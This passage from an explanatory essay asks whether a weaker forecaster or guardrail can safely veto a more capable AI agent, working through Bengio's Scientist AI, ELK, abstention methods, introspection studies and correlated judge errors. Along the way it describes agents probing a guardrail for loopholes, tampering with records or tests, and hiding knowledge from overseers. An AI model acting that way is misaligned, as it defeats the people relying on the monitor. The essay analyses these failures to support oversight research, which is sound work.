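| 10% | 0.9 | 94 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 94 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 94 |

If the chance is 10%, the forecaster might as well abstain at random. The fourth premise implies that a weaker forecaster does no better than random abstention on the plans that matter most. For example, the March proposal to postpone maintenance looked like hundreds of routine proposals.

In every row, abstention holds up 94 good actions a month. If an engineer needs half a day to review each one, the reviews take 47 working days a month, which is more than two full-time jobs. If nobody reviews them, the company loses all 94. Abstention also needs a safe default, such as operators who can carry on as before.

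Statisticians use the term "selective classification" for methods that may decline to answer. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to guess, and similar reasoning works for the grid. Suppose a false approval loses £1 million, a false rejection loses £10,000, and a review costs £1,000 and is always correct. If an action has a probability *p* of being harmful, approving it loses £1,000,000 × *p* on average and rejecting it loses £10,000 × (1 − *p*). Review is the cheapest choice when *p* is between 0.1% and 90%.

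This rule works only if *p* is about right. A forecaster that gives the March delay a 0.01% chance of harm will approve it without a review, even if anyone who knew about the line closure would say 60%. To abstain in such a case, the forecaster needs some way to estimate how reliable its own prediction is.

### The worst that any plausible theory predicts

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way for a forecaster to report that it does not know. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote may overrule that member, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest prediction of harm from any member.

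Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the forecaster first weighs them by the data. It gives each theory a starting weight, multiplies that by the probability the theory gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose it has three theories about the March delay and gives them equal starting weights. Compared with the third theory, the first made the data 14 times as probable and the second made them five times as probable.

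| Theory | Weight after the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No danger: the work can wait | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Wear: the transformers are ageing faster than expected | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Line closure: a city will depend on these transformers in August | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The weighted average of the predictions is 0.0007 + 0.005 + 0.03, or about 3.6%. An overseer who blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of harm would approve the delay.

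The cautious method takes the highest prediction of any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. The line-closure theory has a weight of 0.05 and the combined weight is 1, so it stays only if α is 0.05 or less. If it stays, the forecaster reports a 60% chance of harm and blocks the delay. If α is 0.1, the theory drops out and the highest remaining prediction is 2%, which is lower than the average. The cautious method can therefore be less cautious than averaging when α is too large.

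With a small α, this forecaster blocks the delay even though it rates the line-closure theory as probably false. The agent knows that the line will close, but the forecaster only has to have considered the possibility and not ruled it out. This requirement is much weaker than epistemic dominance, under which the forecaster's estimate would have to include everything useful the agent knew.

### What the theorem guarantees

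Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance predicted by any theory the forecaster keeps

as long as α < δ*w*. Here the true chance is the one given by the correct theory, *w* is that theory's starting weight, and δ is the risk of failure that the designer accepts. In the example, *w* is one third. A designer who accepts a 10% risk of failure must set α below 0.033, which keeps the line-closure theory.

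Bad luck can make the data count against the correct theory for a while, but seldom very strongly. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%, and for a hundredth it is at most 1%. Barring such bad luck, its weight always stays above α. Since all the weights together never exceed 1, the correct theory then always passes the test, and the highest prediction is at least as high as the correct theory's.

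The inequality holds for all actions and all times simultaneously. Even if an agent searched through millions of proposals for one that the forecaster underrates, it would find none, barring the bad luck already allowed for. The agent's ability doesn't appear in the theorem, so the guarantee still holds when the forecaster is weaker than the agent.

It rests on strong assumptions, though. One of the forecaster's theories must be exactly right and start with some weight. The forecaster must also calculate all the weights and predictions correctly, which is impossible in practice for theories of any complexity. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but they say that making sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimates is an open problem.

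Tampering with records is another difficulty. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the agent falsifies a record, the data will favour the theory about records. With a small enough α, the forecaster keeps both theories until the first act of tampering, so it can still block that act if tampering counts as harm under the theory about real harm.

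The same paper has a simpler version for data drawn independently from a single unchanging source. The correct theory then eventually gains nearly all the weight, and the forecaster can use whichever theory has the highest product of weight and predicted harm. But the guarantee begins only after "enough" data, and the paper gives no figure for how much. An agent that learns and changes its behaviour also doesn't produce data of this kind.

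### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods on a simulated agent choosing among ten slot machines. Each machine has some of ten possible features, and a hidden rule determines which features count. A machine's average payout is the number of its features that count, and random noise varies each payout slightly. The agent learns the rule as it plays and prefers machines it expects to pay well. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most attractive machines are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns.

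There are 1,024 possible rules, and the forecaster can weigh them all exactly, so this is about the most favourable test one could design. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each version of the forecaster.

With α close to 1, the cautious forecaster seldom blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned very little reward. At values in between, the forecaster performed much like one that took the plain average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both.

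The theorem helps to explain this. Each rule starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.0001 for a 90% guarantee. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. For larger values of α, the forecaster still overestimated the danger more often than the theorem required, but mostly for fairly safe machines. It usually underestimated the danger of machines with a 50% chance of exploding.

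Even a version of the forecaster that knew the hidden rule couldn't protect an agent from a lax threshold. When the threshold allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, deaths were common. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has about a 93% chance of dying. Even with a threshold of one in 1,000 on the grid, 1,000 actions at that level of risk would lead to at least one harmful result 63% of the time.

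Exact reasoning over a complete list of theories didn't remove the trade-off between false approvals and false rejections. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as the first problem left to solve, because there may always be a simple theory that fits all the data yet predicts harm from a harmless action.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio's larger proposal, Scientist AI, would use a learned version of this forecaster to screen the actions of other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses them to answer questions. As a guardrail, it would list the plausible meanings of a safety rule, then estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them. It would block the action if that chance is too high.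 If the rule forbids "serious disruption to customers", for example, the guardrail would consider one meaning that includes a ten-minute power cut and another that doesn't.

The system would also estimate how far to trust its own probabilities. If it puts the chance of harm at 2%, but its limited computing means the chance could be as high as 15%, an overseer with a 5% threshold should block the action. The 2025 paper calls this uncertainty computational because more computing could reduce it without new data.

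Another rule is that the forecaster refuses questions that rest on a very unlikely premise. The chance of harm given a premise is the chance that both occur, divided by the chance of the premise. If the premise has a probability of 10 in 10 million, and premise and harm together have a probability of 8 in 10 million, the chance of harm is 80%. A forecaster that puts the joint probability at 1 in 10 million is off by less than one in a million, but it will report a 10% chance of harm. A clever agent could look for premises that produce such errors.

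This guardrail might well detect many of the questions it can't answer reliably. But Bengio and colleagues accept that it may not find every valid theory. They compare the search to a nearly blind person's hunt for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher could miss a mountain unless they stood on every spot. Bengio and colleagues also say more research is needed to know whether the guardrail could make a powerful agent safe, particularly one that hides its goals.

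### An honest forecaster with too little to go on

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a more formal case for the forecaster at the centre of this plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to train the forecaster to approach the ideal probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions. They would label most of the training text as things that people said, and only a small part, such as measurements and proved theorems, as fact. The forecaster would have to explain why people say what they say, instead of learning to talk like them. Training would never reward it for what happens after somebody uses its predictions.

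The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it holds back. If going ahead would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the odds would roughly triple, and a guardrail that lets them no more than double would block the action. Holding back means doing nothing, which the paper assumes is safer. If an agent is already running something, the designers would have to supply a safe default.

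The main theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor whose errors help to bring about a harmful result. It says that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of random predictors about equally far from the ideal. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, since real errors are not independent. They argue that C should be small too, because nothing in training rewards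 the dangerous pattern, but they can't yet calculate R or C for a real system.

The paper's theorem measures danger by the ideal probabilities, so it shows that a system with a weaker forecaster is safe only if the ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail. The paper treats this as a separate assumption that designers must check for each use. The assumption can fail when many small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 actions multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01, no single action looks alarming, but together they multiply the odds by about 21,000. The assumption can also fail when the data contain too little information about a danger, and the theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough.

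Second, the paper doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. But a forecaster less capable than the agent often lacks exactly these. Suppose the grid agent knows about the line closure from a contractor's schedule that the forecaster has never seen. An honest forecaster may then put the probability of the August blackout at 0.1% whether or not the company postpones the maintenance, and so approve the delay. Or suppose both have the schedule, but only the agent has time to work out what happens when that line closes. The forecaster is wrong again, even though it hides nothing it knows.

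The agent can also create the coordination that the theorem treats as unlikely. The guardrail will soon block a chatbot that picks harmful replies at random, but a chatbot that has learned what the guardrail passes, or can test many replies in private, may find a harmful reply that passes on almost every turn. This can work even if the guardrail's errors have no pattern, because the chatbot chooses among them. The paper leaves questions designed by an adversary to later work.

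The forecaster's own confidence doesn't solve this. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that people can trust such a system when it is highly confident, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper makes the more careful claim that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some questions, though such questions become rarer as training continues. Rare errors matter little when questions arrive by chance, but they matter much more when a capable agent chooses the questions.

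### Cost, timing and the critics

Bengio discussed the capability gap in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before the July paper came out. He said an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find proposals the guardrail misjudges, as people do when they trick chatbots into breaking their rules. He called the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and a determined opponent will always find a way past it. His main remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together. The guardrail can also reject questions when it has low confidence in its answer.

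He said that a guardrail needs less computing than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also said that an agent might defeat a small monitor less smart than itself, and he agreed that building an equally capable one would roughly double the cost of computing. These claims can both be true if a specialist that uses less computing is good enough to catch ordinary mistakes but not to stop an agent that is looking for its weaknesses.

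Bengio's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued for the weaker system. He said Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself because no other model was as capable, but that a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to judge itself. A less intelligent forecaster built differently would at least be independent. Bengio agreed completely. This argument concerns honesty more than foresight, but a less perceptive forecaster that reports everything it notices may catch more than one that notices everything but doesn't report it.

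LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected to receive hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio thought this would pay for a demonstration, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. He planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and to adapt larger existing ones. He asked for more staff and computing to speed up the engineering over the next year or two. The mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, so the large adapted models, which companies could use soonest, wouldn't have it.

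Wiblin also asked whether the system might answer "I don't know" all the time on subjects such as psychology or politics, where verified facts are scarce. Bengio replied that we want that answer on serious safety questions when the system really doesn't know. For the grid company, though, each such answer means another blocked action or another review.

One critic argues that a system that only reads can't in general work out what causes what, and that laboratories whose AI can experiment will always be ahead. If so, the forecaster would fall further behind the agent as the agent experimented. Another reader replies that a system can learn much about causes from the order of events and from what people say about them. Bengio answers that the forecaster can learn from records of any agent's actions and their results. This would help with the grid if the company passes on the agent's records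 and the forecaster takes them in quickly. At present, taking them in would mean retraining the forecaster or adding the new information to each question.

Bengio also answers Ball and colleagues, who asked why anyone with a trustworthy and equally intelligent AI would keep using an untrusted one. He sees the guardrail as a way to gain time. In the long run, he wants to build the agent itself from the honest predictor.

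### Training an agent inside an uncertain model

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into a version of this problem years ago. To save time or avoid accidents, they often train an agent inside a learned model of the world, which predicts the result of each action. The agent then tends to find actions that appear to work only because the model predicts their results incorrectly, a failure known as model exploitation.

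Two methods from 2020 made the agent avoid actions about which the model was unsure. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Suppose a familiar way of running the grid has a predicted saving of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and a riskier way has a predicted saving of 14 with an uncertainty of 6. With λ at 1, the adjusted savings are 9 and 8, so the agent prefers the familiar method. With λ at 0.5, they are 9.5 and 11, so it prefers the riskier one. Yu and colleagues proved that if the penalty is always at least as large as the loss the model's error could cause, the agent's real performance will be no worse than its adjusted score.

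MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, is closer to abstention. It trains several models on the same records. If their predictions differ by more than a set amount, the simulated episode ends immediately with a large penalty, so the agent learns to stay in situations where the models agree.

Both methods worked well on simulated robots, but neither had a reliable measure of uncertainty. Several networks trained on the same records can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Partly for this reason, Yu and colleagues dropped the explicit uncertainty estimate in a 2021 successor, COMBO. COMBO instead lowers the value it assigns to imagined situations and actions unlike those in the records.

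A later result suggests that researchers had partly misunderstood why the penalties worked. In 2024 Anya Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, which left no errors to exploit, and the agents failed completely. The imagined episodes were only a few steps long, and the agents overvalued situations that they reached only at the last step, because training never showed what followed. The penalties had apparently helped by keeping the agents away from such situations. A forecaster that looks one month ahead has the same weakness. It can be certain and correct about everything in that month and still misjudge what the city's condition at the end of the month will lead to.

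### Abstaining on inputs that an adversary has chosen

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) proves that abstention can work even against an opponent who has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the forecaster works. The forecaster first learns from ordinary examples with known answers. It then receives a batch of new cases, any of which the opponent may have chosen, and decides which to answer.

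The forecaster first chooses a rule that fits the known examples. It then looks for a rival rule that agrees with the first on nearly all the ordinary examples but disagrees on many of the new cases. It abstains on the cases where the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more rivals. If the chosen rule were still wrong about many of the remaining cases, the correct rule would be such a rival, and the search would have found it.

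With *n* known examples and *n* new cases, both the share of new cases that it answers wrongly and the share of ordinary cases on which it abstains are at most about

√(*d*/*n*)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here *d* measures how varied the possible rules are. If *d* is 100 and *n* is a million, this comes to 1%. The opponent's ability makes no difference.

However, the limit on needless abstention applies only to cases like those in training, so the forecaster may abstain on everything unfamiliar, including the unusual switching patterns that make a capable agent worth having. The proof also assumes that the correct rule is among those the forecaster considers, and that the forecaster's inputs determine the right answer. The March delay violates the second assumption because the same proposal is harmful in a year with the line closure and harmless in a year without it, so no rule based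 only on the proposal can be right in both years.

Surbhi Goel and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to cases that arrive one at a time, as an agent's actions do. Their forecaster is not penalized for abstaining on a case that the opponent inserted. If it is given the distribution of ordinary cases, it makes few mistakes in total. For most kinds of rule, their result depends on having that distribution. A grid company could perhaps estimate it from years of records, but the estimate would hold only while the grid and its customers stayed much the same.

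### When no theory contains the harm

All these methods depend on the forecaster having some sign of doubt, such as theories that disagree or a case that looks unfamiliar. The most serious objection is that a forecaster may have no doubt, because none of its theories includes the harm. The engineers who first filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons had no theory involving ozone, so comparing their theories would not have revealed the danger.

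If the forecaster in the March example had never thought of the line closure, it would divide all the weight between the other two theories. Its average predicted chance of harm would drop from 3.6% to 0.6%, and the highest from 60% to 2%. The less capable forecaster would therefore be more confident, and quiet months would increase its confidence further.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio regards missing theories as the serious danger. Including some false theories only makes a forecaster overcautious, but missing a true one can make it confidently wrong about harm. The forecaster can't easily discover the gap by sampling its own ideas, because it almost never generates the missing theory.

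One remedy is for the forecaster to consider more theories, in principle every theory that a computer program can express, with less starting weight for longer ones. This would include the correct theory, but perhaps with very little weight. If each extra binary digit halves a theory's weight, a theory starts with about a quadrillionth of the weight of one 50 digits shorter. To be sure of keeping the correct theory, the designer would have to set α so low that the forecaster also kept a vast number of absurd ones, some of which would predict disaster from any action. The forecaster would then reject almost everything, as one did in the slot-machine experiment.

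Reserving some probability for a theory nobody has thought of fails in a similar way. If that theory gives every action the same chance of harm, it provides no reason to block one action rather than another. To give different actions different chances, the forecaster would have to know part of what it is missing.

Bengio suggests that the forecaster should know at least what humans know. If it has absorbed every theory in the scientific literature, it should predict harm whenever a person using a plausible published theory would. This minimum might have been enough in March, because every grid engineer knows that lines close for repairs. It would not have helped with chlorofluorocarbons before 1974. It also would not supply particular facts, such as which line a contractor will close in August, and an agent that runs the grid will learn many of these.

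He also proposes searching deliberately for overlooked theories and thinking longer about difficult cases. With 1,000 proposals a month, the grid forecaster could spend about 43 minutes on each. That might make up for a smaller network on maintenance plans, but not on a switching decision due within a minute. More computing reduces these errors in principle, but the agent may have more of it too.

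His last reply applies only when the agent and the forecaster are the same system. If that system uses one set of theories both to plan actions and to predict their harm, a theory missing from its forecasts is also missing from its plans. The agent could still cause an unforeseen harm by accident, but not on purpose. A company that pairs a capable agent with a separate, weaker forecaster doesn't have this protection, because the agent may hold a theory that the forecaster lacks.

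## Sharing weights or training between agent and forecaster

A developer could try to remove the gap between the agent and the forecaster by training both on the same data, starting them as copies of one model, or making them parts of a single network. The more they share, the less information the agent has that the forecaster lacks. But sharing also makes the forecaster more likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, and perhaps to pick up its aims.

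### The same data

The grid company could begin by giving the forecaster everything the agent sees, including the contractor's schedule. But two models can learn different things from the same data. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to a question would be an even number. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind and number of records of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6%.

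GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Even with this much data, GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself.

A forecaster with a veto needs to predict the agent's behaviour mainly when an action leaves the agent with more to decide, as when the grid agent asks to buy reserve power for a year. Unfortunately, the skill didn't extend to such cases. The models couldn't predict features of their longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

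### The same starting model

If models predict themselves better than outsiders do, a forecaster that began as a copy of the agent might share the advantage. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) examined how much any such advantage depends on being exactly the same model. They measured which of two sentences each of 21 open models gave the higher probability. They then asked each model which sentence was better English, and compared its answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

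The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from this pattern. The answers of a close relative, such as a model that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training, matched them about as well.

*Looking Inward* and the sentence experiment seem to conflict, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile them. Models do predict themselves better than others can, because they have their own learned concepts to work with, but this doesn't show that they observe their own thinking. That distinction matters a lot to researchers who study introspection but less to an overseer, since a forecaster that predicts the agent well is useful whatever the reason. If the advantage comes from similarity, the forecaster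 could be a separate copy with its own later training and keep much of it.

It is unclear how much advantage a forecaster gets from sharing weights or training with the agent. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which models guess the temperature used to generate a given sentence. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's writing is. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that models guessed their own temperature no better than other models'. A survey from the same year, *Agentic Large Language Models*, calls the evidence mixed.

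A forecaster copied from the agent also goes out of date if the agent is then trained further, because the copy's predictions would have no way to reflect the change. An agent's predictions about itself can partly reflect it. Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training that changed its behaviour, without telling it how its answers to questions about itself should change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

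### Reading the agent's activations

The forecaster could also receive the agent's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. If the agent has worked out that a city will depend on three neglected electrical transformers, its activations should contain some trace of this, even if the agent never mentions it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe in words what the activations of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, represent. The training examples were features, which are patterns in the activations that respond to one kind of text, such as names of cities. One test used new features. The other used whole activations, which are harder to describe because each mixes many features together. Scores on both tests are out of 100.

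| What describes Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, first taught to convert the smaller model's activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B without that step | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Looking up the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

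A closely related model did as well as the model itself, which fits the sentence experiment. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, and on whole activations it also did worse than a simple lookup. For this task, a forecaster gains more from resembling the agent than from being larger, so a small forecaster descended from the agent might interpret it better than a much stronger but unrelated model.

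Describing a feature is very different from reporting that a plan will black out a city. The models were trained on feature labels from existing automatic tools, so they learned to reproduce what those tools find. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for what an agent knows about the consequences of its plan.

Such tests are also easy to pass for the wrong reason. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report facts about their own activations, and found that a simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well. When the facts were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise reports that standard benchmarks for describing activations in words can be solved without access to them.

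A forecaster that guesses from a proposal's wording would fail on the March delay, whose wording looked routine. To find out whether its forecaster uses information from the agent itself, a company therefore has to test it on proposals whose wording doesn't hint at their consequences.

### Two heads on one network

The plan Christiano described to Alfour in 2022 shares the most between agent and forecaster. It uses one network with two heads, which are final parts that each turn the work of the earlier layers into one kind of output. The planner head proposes actions, and the supervisor head answers questions about them.

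A person trains both the planner and the supervisor. The person might ask how turning on a machine will affect the temperature in a room, and the supervisor might predict a 30% chance that it falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same. The person asks further questions, compares other possible answers, and rewards the supervisor for accuracy. The person also uses the supervisor's help to judge and reward the planner's proposals. Both heads receive the same data, and training adjusts the shared layers for both jobs.

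Sharing layers between the agent and the forecaster makes a veto more practical. The layers process the situation once for both, so the forecast adds little computation to running the agent.

As with epistemic dominance, the supervisor only has to match the planner's own beliefs. Christiano was hopeful because he thought training could always produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and so would produce a different supervisor only if it scored better.

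Something else may well score as well or better, as Christiano himself had argued a year earlier. In his earlier writing on universality, he listed joint training and shared weights among the practical designs, but thought none of them would plausibly be enough without a further mechanism.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many anti-theft devices, which are too complicated for people to operate. A network predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Some videos look good only because the actions put a fake diamond in front of the camera. The network must in some sense have this information, or it couldn't have predicted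 the video.

The obvious remedy is to add a second head, the reporter, which uses the network's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. One translates the information inside the network into human terms. The other answers with whatever a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

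| Case | Reporter that says what the network knows | Reporter that says what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Still there | Still there |
| A thief carries it out in plain view | Gone | Gone |
| Clumsy tampering that anyone would notice | Gone | Gone |
| Tampering that nobody could notice | Gone | Still there |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and on those the reporters give identical answers, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the labels contain mistakes, training favors the reporter that copies people. For example, if people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases, a reporter that copies them perfectly matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfectly honest one matches 980.

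This is why sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the reporter's answers will reflect the information those weights encode. The reporter can use the layers that encode the fact that the diamond is gone, but nothing in training makes it use them to report that fact.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

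AI assistants could teach people the missing physics so that people could label those cases too. But finding a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computing than building one that also explains why, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computing than the unsafe system. Alternatively, people could adopt whatever way of thinking predicts the videos best. In the worst case, it doesn't include ordinary things like diamonds, so nobody could use it to say whether one was still in the vault.

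The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to change the reward instead of the data, giving extra reward to reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since an honest reporter draws on more information. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find believable.

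These failures might not happen. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can imagine one plausible case in which it fails, and they grant that training may most naturally produce a reporter that translates the network's knowledge. So they have shown that a grid company couldn't count on a reporter to be honest, but not that the reporter would mislead it.

The problem is also limited to harms that the instruments don't record, as when the agent alters a safety test so that it still passes. Even the reporter that imitates people looks at the predicted video, so it benefits from the network's predictions. If the network predicts the grid's readings through August, a blackout caused by the March delay will appear in them. Any engineer would recognise the blackout, so the imitating reporter would report it.

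People also don't need to understand how an action would cause harm in order to veto it. If an honest reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone, they can refuse the action without knowing how the trick works.

### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

A forecaster might also learn what the agent knows without looking inside it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its surroundings, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices.

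The proof assumes surroundings with a finite number of states, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent always sees the whole state. The agent accepts goals made of up to *n* steps in order, or a choice between several such goals. On each one, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true chance that an action leads to some state, the recovered estimate is off by at most

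√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose closing a switch trips a breaker 30% of the time. The agent succeeds if it presses button A and the breaker then trips at most 50 times in 100 closures, or if it presses button B and the breaker then trips more than 50 times. A competent agent presses A. If we lower the figure from 50 to 10, it presses B. As we try the figures in between, its choice changes at around 30, which reveals the 30% chance without our having to close the switch.

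If δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of 30%. With 1,001 steps, it is within about 2 points. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long plans, which is when an overseer most needs it. The same method works for every agent that meets the conditions, so whoever asks the questions needs no particular skill. Richens and colleagues suggest that safety methods that depend on a world model could use one recovered this way.

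They tested it in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had low average error. That error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, act partly at random, or can pursue a smaller range of goals.

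The guarantee is weak for rare events. If closing the switch causes a blackout 1 time in 1,000, an estimate from goals of 101 steps could be off by nearly 5 in 1,000. To keep the error below 1 in 1,000, the agent would have to handle goals of more than 2,200 steps. An agent can be generally competent without having learned much about rare disasters, which leaves the forecaster little to recover.

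Scale is another obstacle. The simulated world has 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, probabilities to estimate. A grid section with 60 switches has about a billion billion possible settings, not counting variations in weather.

The agent also has to try its best at every goal we give it. If it wanted to hide something, it could press the wrong button, and the theorem would no longer apply. A misunderstanding could have the same effect. If the agent takes "the diamond is in the vault" to mean that the camera shows a diamond, the recovered model will describe what the camera shows, which is the problem of the two reporters again.

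Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a world model from the choices of an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent doesn't need one. Developers who train agents to plan less far ahead may therefore lose some of this method's benefit, but they also need it less.

### Mistakes that models have in common

Resemblance between forecaster and agent, an advantage in the cases so far, becomes a drawback when the agent is wrong. If the agent proposes a harmful action because it is wrong about how a relay works, a forecaster built on the same layers probably makes the same mistake.

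Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree a lot by chance, so the measure has to allow for this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. In its simplest form, the measure is

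(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A result of 0 would mean their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 would mean they always coincide. The full version also takes into account whether the models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

Earlier studies had found that AI judges favour their own outputs, and the usual remedy was to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues found that this isn't enough. They had nine judges mark other models' answers to thousands of hard exam questions, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of the correlation arose because good judges resemble good models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the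 researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. A grid company that used this judge to choose between the two as agents would have picked the weaker one.

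Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They studied models from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, using a forecaster from a different company gives less independence than it used to, and a somewhat weaker or older forecaster might be worth having partly because its mistakes differ from the agent's.

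Differences between models also help in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two differed more. Goel and colleagues think this is because each model had knowledge the other lacked. When an overseer uses forecasts as rewards, the agent may learn little from a forecaster that is too similar to it.

### Traits that pass between models

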